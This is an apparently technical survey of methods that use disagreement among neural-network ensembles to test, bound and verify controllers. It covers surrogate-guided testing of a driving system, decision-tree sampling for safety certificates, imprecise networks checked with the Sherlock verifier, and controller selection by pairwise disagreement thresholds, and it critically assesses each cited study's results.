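*wᵢ* = (Σ*e* − *eᵢ*)/((*k* − 1)Σ*e*).

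For example, models with training errors of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 42, 33 and 25 percent. The measure of disagreement was the width, which could be large here either because there was too little data or because one type of model fitted the simulator badly.

Each round had two stages:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better scenarios, searched the surrogates' predictions. For each remaining requirement, it returned the scenario with the worst predicted violation and the one with the greatest disagreement. The simulator ran both.
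2. The method took the most critical fifth of all simulated scenarios, grouped similar ones, and trained one small surrogate per group. It then simulated the worst scenario that each of these surrogates predicted. This stage did not use disagreement.

The first stage thus tested starting points like D and B in the same round. The second stage focused on the areas around scenarios already close to a violation.

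Ul Haq and colleagues ran SAMOTA, random search and the established genetic algorithms MOSA and FITEST for two hours each and repeated the test 20 times. SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than the other three. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen SAMOTA run beat a randomly chosen random-search run 81 percent of the time. The figure was 56 percent for MOSA and 52 percent for FITEST, and neither was significantly better than random search. Both genetic algorithms simulated every candidate and completed only about five generations in two hours, whereas SAMOTA completed more than 800 on its surrogates.

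For the first 40 minutes, SAMOTA found violations more slowly than MOSA because its surrogates needed some data before they helped. A second version started with an archive of 587 simulated scenarios and was ahead from the start, but after two hours its advantage over the version without the archive was no longer significant. Creating that archive takes two to four days at five to ten minutes per scenario, so starting with an archive makes sense only if the simulations already exist.

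This experiment does not show how much disagreement contributed, because Ul Haq and colleagues never ran SAMOTA without the most uncertain scenarios. The benefit might come entirely from replacing slow simulations with fast predictions. They cite earlier work in which simulating the most uncertain candidates as well as the best predicted ones was a promising strategy, but that work used mathematical test problems with up to 30 inputs and did not involve a driving system or a safety specification.

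### Decision trees that mark whole regions

So far, every round has returned single inputs. If evaluating an input is cheap, an ensemble can instead mark whole regions where violations occur. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use decision trees in this way to correct a learned safety certificate. The certificate is a network that gives each state of a system a number, and it certifies the states where this number is zero or less. It is valid if it meets two conditions:

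- Every certified state satisfies the safety limits, for example that a robot arm does not touch a wall.
- From every certified state, the controller takes the system to another certified state.

Together, these conditions keep the system within the limits forever. The certificate has an error at any state that breaks either condition. The robot might still be safe from that state, but the certificate no longer proves it.

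Clement and colleagues sample many states, label each by whether it breaks a condition, and train an ensemble of decision trees on different random draws from these samples. Each tree divides the state space into boxes using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the arm's first joint is above 30 degrees. The method draws new states from regions that the trees consistently classify as violating, and checks each state exactly. It relies on agreement among the trees because the aim is to collect violations rather than to learn about uncertain states. The confirmed violations become training data for the certificate. When several rounds in a row produce no violation, a formal verifier checks the whole state space.

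The trees come from an earlier method that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues developed in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) to find all inputs to which a network gives a certain output. They train the trees on 20,000 random samples and keep every box whose samples all produce that output, even if only one tree proposes it. A box with few samples may meet this condition by chance, so they draw new inputs from it and discard the box if any of them produces a different output. By the formula from statistical verification, if about 1,380 new inputs all pass, they can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.5 percent of the box produces that output.

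On an aircraft-control task called Dubins Rejoin, the check reduced the share of the boxes' volume that lacked the property from 3.43 percent to 0.3 percent. It also reduced the number of boxes from 308 to 136, while they still covered 90 percent of the target region. An older method with a single tree needed 4,929 boxes to cover 85 percent before it ran into memory problems.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, but the proof needs far more samples than they used. For two inputs and trees five questions deep, it needs at least 1.4 million samples, and each additional input multiplies that number by 32. In the experiments, they instead estimated coverage with new random samples.

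Clement and colleagues compared the trees with a gradient attack, which repeatedly moves a state in the direction that makes a violation more likely. The table shows averages over three random initialisations. Each percentage is the share of truly safe starting states that the final, formally verified certificate covered.

| Task (state variables) | Safe states certified, gradient attack | Safe states certified, trees | Time, gradient attack | Time, trees |
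|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart and pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Small racing car (4) | none within 150 minutes | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The trees saved time on every task, but they clearly enlarged the certified region only for the robot arm and the racing car. The differences on the pendulum and the unicycle are within the variation between runs. The trees did slightly worse on the cart and pole. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved edge of the violating region there, which straight-sided boxes approximate badly.

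They also replaced the trees with uniform random sampling and left everything else the same. On the pendulum, random sampling took 1,934 training steps on average to reach a verified certificate, compared with 1,563 for the trees. The random runs varied by about 500 steps, so the trees' advantage is uncertain. On the robot arm, random sampling failed to produce a verified certificate within 5,000 steps, while the trees needed about 2,130. Random sampling is a reasonable choice with two state variables but can fail with six, probably because violations become too rare to hit as the certificate improves. If violations fill a millionth of the state space, 10,000 random states have only a 1 percent chance of including one.

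The trees have a similar weakness because they too are trained on random samples and cannot mark a region that contains none. When they provide too few violations, the method searches around those already found. That leaves the verifier to find any violations elsewhere, if it finishes in time.

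## Finding the point of greatest disagreement with a formal verifier

Random sampling can also miss the start on which the surrogates disagree most, and the risk grows with the number of inputs. A region that spans half the range of each of 20 inputs fills about a millionth of the input space, so 100,000 random candidates have a 9 percent chance of including any point from it. Because the surrogates are small networks with known parameters, a verifier can search the whole space instead. The testing loop in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier to choose where to run simulations, and again at the end to compute a lower bound on the system's performance. Performance can be any number that describes a whole run, such as the margin.

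### Upper and lower envelopes

An imprecise neural network is an ensemble that predicts a range. For each input, the upper envelope *U* is the highest member prediction and the lower envelope *L* is the lowest. The uncertainty is the width, *U* − *L*. On the wet slope, *U* is 6 metres and *L* is −3. The member that gives the highest prediction for one input may give the lowest for another.

In a deep ensemble, each member learns on its own to predict the average result. The members of an imprecise network train together, and their shared aim is that the range from *L* to *U* contains the results. For a run with true margin *y*, the loss is

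max(*y* − *U*, 0)² + max(*L* − *y*, 0)² + *β*(*U* − *L*).

The first term penalises results above the upper envelope, and the second penalises results below the lower one. With only these terms, the networks could avoid any penalty by making the range very wide. The third term prevents this by penalising width, and the engineer sets the strength of that penalty through the tightness parameter *β*. Only the highest and lowest members affect the loss on a given run, so in an ensemble of three, that run does not train the middle member.

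Oala, Heiss and colleagues introduced this loss in *Interval Neural Networks* (2020) for a single network whose parameters are ranges instead of numbers. They used it to estimate errors in reconstructed medical images. They suggest setting *β* close to the average absolute error of the network's predictions.

Suppose repeated runs of the braking car from the same start give margins spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. A small increase in *U* adds to the width penalty but reduces the overshoot, which is the distance by which a result exceeds *U*, or zero if it doesn't. With *β* = 0.1, the loss is lowest when *L* is 1 metre and *U* is 9 metres, so the range contains 80 percent of the results. With *β* = 0.001, the best range runs from 0.1 to 9.9 metres and contains 98 percent.

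The width in this example comes entirely from aleatoric uncertainty, so width doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone. As in any ensemble, the members can drift apart where there are no runs, because the loss doesn't constrain them there. But the loss also keeps them apart where there are many runs with scattered results, so a search for the widest point may keep returning to noisy starts.

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues defend width as a measure of uncertainty by showing that it has four properties theorists ask of such measures. For example, it is never negative, it is zero when all members agree, and it is at least as large for a range as for any range inside it. None of these properties connects width to the size of the errors.

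### How Sherlock searches a network

The verifier in this loop is Sherlock, which Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. It computes the highest and lowest outputs of a ReLU network over a region with flat sides, such as a box. To find the highest output, it works as follows:

1. Start from any point in the region. The network is a linear formula around that point until some ReLU switches on or off, so linear programming can find the best point of the linear piece. Continue from there until the output stops rising, and call the final output *u*.
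2. Check whether any input in the region gives an output of at least *u* plus a chosen tolerance. This check is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.
3. If such an input exists, go back to step 1 and continue from it. If not, the true maximum lies between *u* and *u* plus the tolerance.

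The search must end because each return to step 1 raises *u* by at least the tolerance. If *u* starts at 4 metres, the true maximum is 9 metres and the tolerance is 0.1 metres, the search needs at most 50 rounds. Step 1 is fast, but the check in step 2 can take exponentially long in the worst case. Dutta, Jha and colleagues found that Sherlock worked consistently on random networks of up to 100 units, or up to 250 if most connections were missing. They also applied it to networks with up to 1,500 units.

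The greatest width is the largest difference between any two members. That difference is the output of a ReLU network that places the two members side by side and subtracts one output from the other. With three members, a verifier can maximise each of the six ordered differences and keep the largest result. Variance would be harder to maximise because it contains squares, which a linear solver cannot handle directly.

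### The loop

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues used three members, each with two layers of 50 ReLUs, and ran the loop as follows:

1. Simulate 200 random starts and train the ensemble on the results.
2. Use Sherlock to find the start where the ensemble is widest.
3. Draw 200 random starts from a small box around that point and simulate them.
4. Add these runs to the training data and the box to a list of explored sets, then retrain the ensemble.
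5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 20 rounds are complete.

This takes 4,200 simulations in total. Sampling a box gives the networks data on the area around the widest point as well as the point itself. If step 3 simulated only that point, the next search might pick another right beside it.

On a machine with 96 processor cores, the searches took 1.3 seconds on average for a task with 4 inputs, 31 seconds for one with 47 and 127 seconds for one with 29, so even the slowest task needed only about 42 minutes for all 20 rounds. The times varied a lot between searches and were usually longer for larger search intervals. Each search had a limit of 5,000 seconds. A search that reaches such a limit may return a point where the disagreement isn't the greatest.

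Sherlock examines the ensemble's predictions over the whole input space, but the simulations cover only a tiny part of that space when there are many inputs. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues describe each box as half as wide as the full range of starting values, so a box fills a sixteenth of the space with 4 inputs and less than a hundred-trillionth with 47. Twenty such boxes leave almost all of the 47-input space untested.

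### A lower bound on performance

After the last round, Sherlock searches each explored set for the lowest value of the lower envelope. To get a lower bound, the tester takes the smallest of these values and subtracts a slack of *λβ*, where *λ* sets the confidence level. Suppose the lowest prediction for the braking car is 1.2 metres, *β* is 0.01 and *λ* is 20. The slack is then 0.2 metres and the lower bound is 1.0 metre.

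The list of explored sets begins with the entire set of possible starts, so this minimum also covers starts far from any simulation. Sherlock proves that no member predicts a value below this minimum, up to Sherlock's tolerance. The proof does not cover the car itself, whose true margin could be −5 metres at a start where all three members predict 3 metres. The claim about the car is statistical and depends on how well the envelopes contain the car's results.

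Even if the guarantee holds, a lower bound of 1.0 metre doesn't rule out violations, because with *λ* = 20, up to 5 percent of runs may fall outside the range the guarantee describes, and some of these may have negative margins.

### The guarantee for one distribution

Suppose the training runs come from one distribution and training has reached the minimum of the loss. If the whole upper envelope moves up by a tiny amount *ε*, the average width penalty rises by *βε* and the average squared overshoot falls by 2*ε* times the average overshoot. At the minimum, these two changes must cancel. Therefore

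average overshoot above *U* = *β*/2.

By the same argument, the average shortfall below *L* is *β*/2. In the example with *β* = 0.1, one run in ten exceeds 9 metres, by half a metre on average. The average overshoot over all runs is therefore 0.05 metres, which matches *β*/2.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. If a quantity is never negative and has average *A*, it reaches a value *c* with probability at most *A*/*c*. The overshoot above *U* therefore reaches *λβ* with probability at most (*β*/2)/(*λβ*) = 1/(2*λ*). Adding the same probability for the lower side gives

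probability that *L* − *λβ* ≤ *y* ≤ *U* + *λβ* is at least 1 − 1/*λ*.

With *λ* = 20, at most 2.5 percent of results lie beyond the slack on each side, so the widened range contains at least 95 percent. Markov's inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so its bound is often very loose. In the example, the slack is 2 metres, and the widened range from −1 to 11 metres contains every result.

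The proof by Dutta, Caprio and colleagues follows the same steps and reaches the same total of 1/*λ*. A tester concerned only with low margins can ignore the upper side. In that case, *λ* = 20 gives 97.5 percent, and *λ* = 10 gives 95 percent with half the slack.

The guarantee depends on the average overshoot in use, but training controls only the average overshoot on the training runs. Oala and colleagues likewise note that their version holds only for the distribution of the training data. Networks can also fit the training runs so closely that new runs from the same distribution overshoot more. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring errors on held-out runs. The loop has no such step, but an engineer could add one by measuring the average overshoot on new runs. If that average were three times *β*/2 on each side, the limit on failures would triple from 5 to 15 percent.

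Training may not reach the required minimum even on its own data. The derivation moves the upper envelope without moving the lower one, but the same member may be highest for some starts and lowest for others, so changing it can move both envelopes. If training stops where shifting all members up or down together would not help, the average overshoots above and below are equal, but both could still be larger than *β*/2. Sufficiently flexible networks can adjust each envelope separately, but training is not guaranteed to find those adjustments.

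The guarantee is also an average over starts, so some starts can fail more often than others. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues show that the share of starts whose own failure probability exceeds *a* is at most 1/(*λa*). With *λ* = 20, up to 10 percent of starts could fail more than half the time, and the bound doesn't limit the share that fail more than 5 percent of the time.

### Extending the guarantee to a family of distributions

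A car or robot in use rarely meets exactly the mix of starts that the testers sampled. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues therefore want the same guarantee to hold for many distributions at once. They begin with a base distribution *P*, which picks one of the explored sets with given probabilities and then draws a start evenly from it. The family contains every distribution of the form

(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*,

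where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 and *Q* is any distribution of starts. If *α* is 0.1, nine starts in ten follow the base distribution on average, and the tenth can come from anywhere. *Q* could even produce the same worst start every time. The theory also allows several possible distributions of results from each start.

Training now minimises the highest average loss under any distribution in the family, rather than the average loss under one distribution. If the average overshoot on each side is at most *β*/2 for every distribution in the family, Markov's inequality gives the same guarantee of 1 − 1/*λ* for each one.

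This condition is much harder to meet than the one for a single distribution. Suppose the widened range fails for 5 percent of runs under *P*, and *Q* produces only starts where it always fails. With *α* = 0.1, the total failure rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, the networks would have to make good predictions even for starts that nobody has simulated, because *Q* can include any of them. A finite set of runs is not enough to determine the worst-case loss over this family of distributions, and Dutta, Caprio and colleagues don't explain how their training approximates it.

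The proof also has a gap, because it assumes without giving a reason that the distribution with the highest loss also has the highest average overshoot. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss shows that the average overshoot is *β*/2 under the distribution with the highest loss, but the guarantee requires this limit under the one with the highest average overshoot. The two distributions can differ because the loss squares each overshoot. Suppose every run overshoots by 1 metre under one distribution and one run in five overshoots by 3 metres under another, with equal widths. The second has a higher average squared overshoot, 1.8 against 1, but a lower average overshoot, 0.6 metres against 1.

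Dutta, Caprio and colleagues state that the family includes the uniform distribution over all starts, which they use in their tests. This is true if the tester is allowed to put all the weight of *P* on the full starting set. If *P* has fixed weights and draws many of its starts from small boxes, the claim is true only for a large *α*. With many inputs, *α* would have to be close to 1, and the family would then contain almost every distribution.

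### Results on ten simulated tasks

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues tested the loop on ten control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart, with 4 inputs, to controlling a humanoid body, with 47. They trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to maximize its reward. The surrogates predicted the average reward per time step from the starting state.

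With *λ* = 20, the target was 95 percent coverage. In simulations from 20,000 random starts per task, at least 99.7 percent of runs were above the lower bound in every task when *β* was 0.001. When *β* was 0.01 or 0.0001, at least 99.1 percent were above it.

These results show that the bounds were cautious, partly by design. Each bound comes from the start with the lowest prediction but applies to all starts, most of which should do better. Coverage also doesn't measure how close a bound is to the truth. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the lower bound was 9.1 with *β* = 0.001 and 3.97 with *β* = 0.0001, although the slack differed by only 0.018. At least 99.8 percent of runs were above the bound in both cases, so the bound of 3.97 was lower than it needed to be. The paper gives one bound per setting, so it is unclear how much the bounds would vary if the loop were repeated.

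None of these numbers measures safety. Average reward usually combines several aims, such as moving forward and using little force, and a run with a good average can still include a dangerous moment. The average also covers only the steps before the run ends. In the pole-balancing task, the reward is 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so a run where the pole falls after 20 steps can have almost as high an average as one where it never falls. The loop would work the same way if it measured performance by the margin. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues mention this option but don't test it in their experiments.

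### Comparison with conformal prediction

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues also compared the widened ranges with conformal prediction, which they trained and calibrated on runs from the loop. When test runs started from the same mixture of explored sets, the conformal ranges contained 93 to 97 percent of results, and the imprecise networks' ranges contained 99 to 100 percent.

A second test used starting points drawn evenly from the whole starting set and added robust conformal prediction, where *γ* is the size of the shift it allows for. The table shows the coverage and average range width for each task, with *β* = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.02.

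| Task (inputs) | Conformal | Robust conformal | Imprecise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum (4) | 100% / 0.0012 | 97% / 0.0012 | 100% / 0.042 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum (6) | 94% / 0.0067 | 99% / 0.0079 | 100% / 0.051 |
| Reacher (8) | 91% / 0.033 | 97% / 0.036 | 100% / 0.085 |
| Swimmer (10) | 92% / 0.0028 | 95% / 0.0036 | 100% / 0.050 |
| Hopper (12) | 97% / 2.9 | 98% / 3.3 | 100% / 2.5 |
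| Half-Cheetah (18) | 93% / 0.49 | 96% / 0.54 | 100% / 1.9 |
| Walker2d (18) | 94% / 5.2 | 96% / 5.6 | 99% / 5.2 |
| Ant (29) | 94% / 3.2 | 97% / 4.1 | 100% / 4.3 |
| Humanoid (47) | 98% / 2.7 | 97% / 3.0 | 99% / 2.8 |
| Humanoid-Standup (47) | 95% / 143 | 98% / 178 | 99% / 305 |

Ordinary conformal prediction missed the 95 percent target on six of the ten tasks, which Dutta, Caprio and colleagues attribute to the changed distribution. However, it also missed the target on four tasks without the change, and its average coverage was almost the same in both tests, at 94.7 and 94.8 percent. The change was apparently too mild to show whether the imprecise networks cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Some of the differences must also be due to chance. On Inverted Pendulum, the conformal methods' reported coverage varied between 96 and 100 percent, although their reported width was always 0.0012.

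The imprecise networks' high coverage came with wide ranges on several tasks. On Inverted Pendulum, their range was 35 times as wide as the conformal one. Nearly all of that width was slack, which adds 2*λβ* = 0.04 to the range on every task, while the envelopes were only about 0.002 apart. On Humanoid-Standup, where the range was 305 wide, the same slack made no practical difference. A sensible *β* therefore depends on the scale of the results.

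Reducing *β* didn't solve the problem. With *β* = 0.0001, the slack on Inverted Pendulum was only 0.004, but the range grew to 0.62, about 2,700 times the conformal width. A small *β* penalizes width only lightly, so training does little to pull the envelopes together, and a few extreme runs may push them apart. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues also noticed that the ranges don't shrink steadily with *β*, and left the best choice to future work.

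Robust conformal prediction reached the target on all ten tasks with *γ* = 0.02, and its ranges were narrower than the imprecise networks' on seven of them. With *γ* = 0.04, it covered 98 or 99 percent of results on every task. At that similar level of coverage, the imprecise networks had narrower ranges on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Robust conformal prediction also requires the tester to estimate the size of the shift in advance, unlike the imprecise networks. Without results from the new conditions, a tester wouldn't know that 0.02 was large enough.

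### Does searching for disagreement help?

The experiments don't show whether choosing simulations by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues vary *β* and measure how the search interval affects Sherlock's running time, but they never train the same ensemble on 4,200 random starts. The comparison with conformal prediction can't settle this, because both methods used runs from the same loop. They also write that their experiments show Gaussian processes falling short on systems with many inputs, but they report no Gaussian process results.

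A test like the one by Moss and colleagues would compare two ensembles, one trained on random runs and the other on the loop's runs, by their average overshoot on new starts. In each round, a third ensemble could use the point of greatest disagreement among 100,000 random candidates instead of Sherlock's result. This would show whether an exact search is worth the computation, since a point with nearly the greatest disagreement may be just as useful for training.

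The point of greatest disagreement is often the wrong place to look for violations, because every ensemble member may predict a safe stop there. Sherlock's search for the lowest prediction suits this purpose better, because its result depends on the predicted margin as well as the disagreement. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues use that search only to calculate the final bound, but an engineer could also run a simulation from the starting state it returns. A negative margin in that simulation would be a real violation. If the margin were well above the prediction, retraining on that run could correct the lower envelope and raise the bound.

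## Comparing trained controllers over a whole input region

A verifier can also compare controllers directly, without surrogates that predict the margin. Suppose an engineer trains 16 brake controllers for the car, varying only their random starting parameters and the order of the training data. All 16 stop the car safely at the speeds they trained on, and the engineer wants to use one of them at higher speeds. The controllers themselves now form the ensemble, and they disagree when, for example, one would brake at 3 m/s² and another at 7 m/s² in the same situation.

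*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of disagreement to choose which controllers to keep. The method is based on the idea that good decision rules resemble each other, while bad ones fail in many different ways. The paper calls this the Karenina hypothesis, after the first line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. If it is true, controllers that agree on unfamiliar inputs probably handle them well.

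### The pairwise disagreement threshold

The pairwise disagreement threshold of two networks is the largest distance between their outputs on any input in a chosen region. For networks with a single output, the distance is usually the absolute difference:

threshold(*N*₁, *N*₂) = maximum of |*N*₁(*x*) − *N*₂(*x*)| over all inputs *x* in the region.

If two brake controllers have a threshold of 0.5 m/s², no combination of speed and distance in the region makes their commands differ by more than that. A single input where their commands differ widely makes the threshold large, however well the two agree elsewhere.

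Sherlock, the verifier in the previous section, finds the greatest difference itself. Amir and colleagues use Marabou, a verifier that answers only yes or no, so they narrow the threshold down step by step:

1. Join the two networks into one that passes the same input to both and returns both outputs.
2. Set a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit equal to the largest difference that seems possible.
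3. Take the value *α* halfway between the limits, and ask Marabou whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by at least *α*.
4. If the answer is yes, *α* becomes the new lower limit. If it is no, *α* becomes the new upper limit. Repeat step 3 until the limits are close enough.

For brake commands between 0 and 8 m/s², the search first checks whether two controllers can differ by at least 4 m/s². Each check halves the interval, so seven checks determine the largest possible difference to within about 0.06 m/s². If the controllers can differ by at least the tested amount *α*, Marabou also returns an input where they do. An engineer could run both controllers from that state to see which one fails.

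### From thresholds to a selection

A controller's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with each of the other controllers. Amir and colleagues score every controller, remove the quarter with the highest scores, and repeat with the rest until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed. The table shows the procedure for five invented brake controllers, with all values in m/s².

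| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with A | – | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Threshold with B | 0.5 | – | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Threshold with C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Threshold with D | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Threshold with E | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Score, first round | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 5.25 |
| Score, second round | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.70 | 4.00 | removed |
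| Score, third round | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | removed | removed |

The procedure recomputes the scores because one unusual controller raises everybody's average. It would keep A, B and C here.

The result would be different if C, D and E shared the same fault. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 between any two controllers in the same group (A and B, or C, D and E) and 5 between controllers in different groups. A and B then score 3.9, while the three faulty controllers score 2.8, so the procedure removes the good ones first. The procedure relies on bad controllers failing in different ways. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) had earlier used a verifier to choose ensembles whose members rarely err on the same input, in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*.

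Amir and colleagues also tried two other removal rules. The largest-gap rule sorts the scores, finds the biggest gap between neighbouring scores and removes every controller above it. The combined rule applies whichever of the other two removes more controllers in that round.

### Results on four tasks

For each task, Amir and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture from different random seeds and kept only those that performed well under the training conditions. They then defined a region of unfamiliar inputs, ran the selection, and simulated every network under new conditions to see which ones still performed well.

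- In Cartpole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It trained within 2.4 units of the centre of a platform and then had to work between 2.4 and 10 units away.
- In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The new conditions moved the goal further away and started the car rolling in the wrong direction.
- Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It trained with initial sending rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link, and then faced rates of 2 to 8 times the capacity, at which the link loses many packets. A second set of controllers had longer training episodes.
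- The arithmetic networks receive ten numbers and have to return the sum of the first two. They trained on numbers between −10 and 10, and the new region extended from −1,000 to 1,000.

The rule that removes a quarter of the networks each time left three networks in every experiment, all of them good. The last column of the table gives the chance that three networks picked at random would all be good.

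| Task | Networks | Poor in new conditions | Good ones discarded | All good by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 2 | 2% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 9 | 39% |
| Aurora, short training | 16 | 9 | 4 | 6% |
| Aurora, long training | 16 | 5 | 8 | 29% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8% |

The Mountain Car result is weak evidence on its own because most of the controllers were already good. If the five experiments were independent, random selection would succeed in all of them about once in 90,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for all five results. The other two removal rules also left only good networks. The paper's main text lists five survivors for Mountain Car, the networks kept by the quarter rule and the largest-gap rule taken together.

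In the short-training Aurora experiment, the procedure first removed the four controllers that performed worst. Amir and colleagues also simulated both sets of Aurora controllers with two other distributions of network conditions over the same range, and report that the selection still worked. The distribution doesn't affect which controllers remain, because the threshold applies equally to every input in the region.

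The discarded networks fit the hypothesis too. In every experiment, pairs of good discarded networks had a lower average threshold than pairs of poor ones. The difference was largest for Aurora with long training, at 9.3 against 25.3. It was smallest for Aurora with short training, at 20.7 against 26.2, so good controllers can disagree almost as strongly as poor ones.

### What the verification costs

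The networks in these experiments are tiny, but some Marabou queries took many hours. Each query ran on one processor with at most 2 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | ReLUs per network | Questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48 | 48,000 | all under 12 hours |
| Mountain Car | 80 | 10,080 | all under 1 hour |
| Aurora | 48 | 24,000 | all but 12 under 12 hours |
| Arithmetic | 30 | 2,295 | over 96% under 1 hour, longest 13.8 hours |

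Ten arithmetic networks form 45 pairs, so each pair took 51 questions. Repeatedly halving an interval of 1,000 to reach the precision of 20 used for this task takes only six. The experiments may have checked a fixed list of values instead, in which case halving would find the same thresholds with far fewer questions. However, the number of pairs still grows roughly with the square of the number of networks, from 120 for 16 networks to 4,950 for 100.

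Each question is also hard in principle. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that proving two ReLU networks never differ by more than a given amount is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network. Their tool, VeryDiff, bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer instead of joining them and analysing the result as one large network. In eight of nine comparisons with other tools, its median speedup on this kind of question was more than tenfold. But this advantage depends on the networks having similar parameters, as a network and a copy with some connections removed do. Controllers trained from different random starts usually have quite different parameters, so they may benefit much less.

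### Replacing the verifier with a cheaper search

Amir and colleagues tested whether the selection needs a verifier. They first used gradient search, which moves an input in the direction that increases the difference between two networks. Any difference it finds is real, but it can miss the largest one and return a threshold that is too low. The table shows how many of the 120 thresholds matched Marabou's and which removal rules then left a poor controller among the controllers that remained.

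| Search | Task | Thresholds matched | Rules that kept a poor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | Aurora, short training | 70 | largest gap |
| Single gradient step | Aurora, long training | 111 | none |
| Repeated gradient steps | Aurora, short training | 104 | largest gap |
| Repeated steps with a sign condition | Mountain Car | 38 | all three |
| Repeated steps with a sign condition | Cartpole | 56 | all three |

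Gradient search did worst on the two tasks that use a more complicated distance, Cartpole and Mountain Car. In both, a controller's output is a push to the left (negative) or right (positive). Amir and colleagues compute the largest difference between two controllers' outputs over inputs where both push right or not at all, do the same for the left, and take the smaller of the two results. A gradient search then has to find inputs that satisfy the sign condition and produce a large difference. For 47 of the Mountain Car pairs, it failed to find such inputs for both directions.

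They justify this distance by saying that good and bad controllers may push in different directions. But the definition leaves out every input where one controller pushes left and the other pushes right, which is the disagreement most likely to matter near the edge of a platform. The selection worked anyway, presumably because the controllers that pushed the wrong way also differed in how hard they pushed.

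The gradient search was also fairly weak. As described, each search starts from the middle of the region and can get stuck at a point where small moves don't increase the difference. Starting from many random points might find some of the larger differences it missed.

When 1,000 random inputs per task replaced the verifier, Marabou, the procedure kept only good controllers in three of the five experiments. In the other two, Mountain Car and Aurora with short training, it sometimes kept poor ones. On Cartpole and on Aurora with long training, the quarter rule even kept the same three controllers as it had with Marabou, which took 48,000 queries for Cartpole.

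Sampling worked less well for the sign condition on Mountain Car, where more than a third of the pairs did not push left on any of the 1,000 inputs. These networks are so small that a computer can evaluate millions of inputs in seconds, so 1,000 is a low number for a fair comparison. The experiments show that a verifier can prevent some bad selections, but they do not show how much of its advantage a larger sample would remove.

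Amir and colleagues also tried the usual measure, the variance of an ensemble's outputs. They measured it for all 560 possible trios of the 16 Cartpole controllers on 10,000 random inputs. Even the trio with the lowest variance included a poor controller.

Sampling alone is unlikely to explain this failure, since sampled thresholds had worked on the same task. The two methods also select controllers differently. The removal procedure compares each controller with all the remaining ones, so a controller needs broad agreement to survive the early rounds. A search over trios only has to find three controllers that behave alike, and some of the 560 trios will do so by chance. Variance over a sample also gives little weight to a few inputs with large differences, whereas the threshold depends only on the largest difference.

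### When good controllers are rare

Most of the controllers in the Mountain Car experiment were good, so Amir and colleagues repeated it with fewer good ones. They combined the four poor controllers with every subset of two, four, six, eight or ten good ones, ran the selection on each combination, and computed the chance that a controller chosen at random from those it kept is good.

| Good / poor controllers | Without selection | Quarter rule | Largest-gap rule |
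|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 4 | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 / 4 | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 / 4 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 / 4 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 / 4 | 33% | 54% | 63% |

The selection improved the odds in every case, but with two good controllers and four poor ones, more than a third of the controllers it kept were poor. With four of each, the quarter rule left at least one poor controller in 372 of 495 combinations. This makes the clean results in the main experiments look less certain. On Cartpole, the procedure succeeded although 11 of the 16 controllers were poor, so the share of good controllers can't be the only factor. The outcome seems to depend on whether the poor controllers resemble each other, which an engineer can't tell in advance.

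### What agreement proves

If each input has only one correct output, a large threshold proves that at least one network in the pair is wrong. When two networks differ by *α* on some input, at least one of them is off by *α*/2 or more. The poor arithmetic networks that the procedure discarded had an average threshold of 299. In a pair with that threshold, at least one network gets some sum wrong by about 150 or more.

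A small threshold proves much less. If sixteen controllers never brake, every pair has a threshold of zero, and the selection would not remove any of them. The initial screening is therefore essential. It removes networks that agree only because they all failed to learn the task, but it can't detect a fault that appears only under the new conditions.

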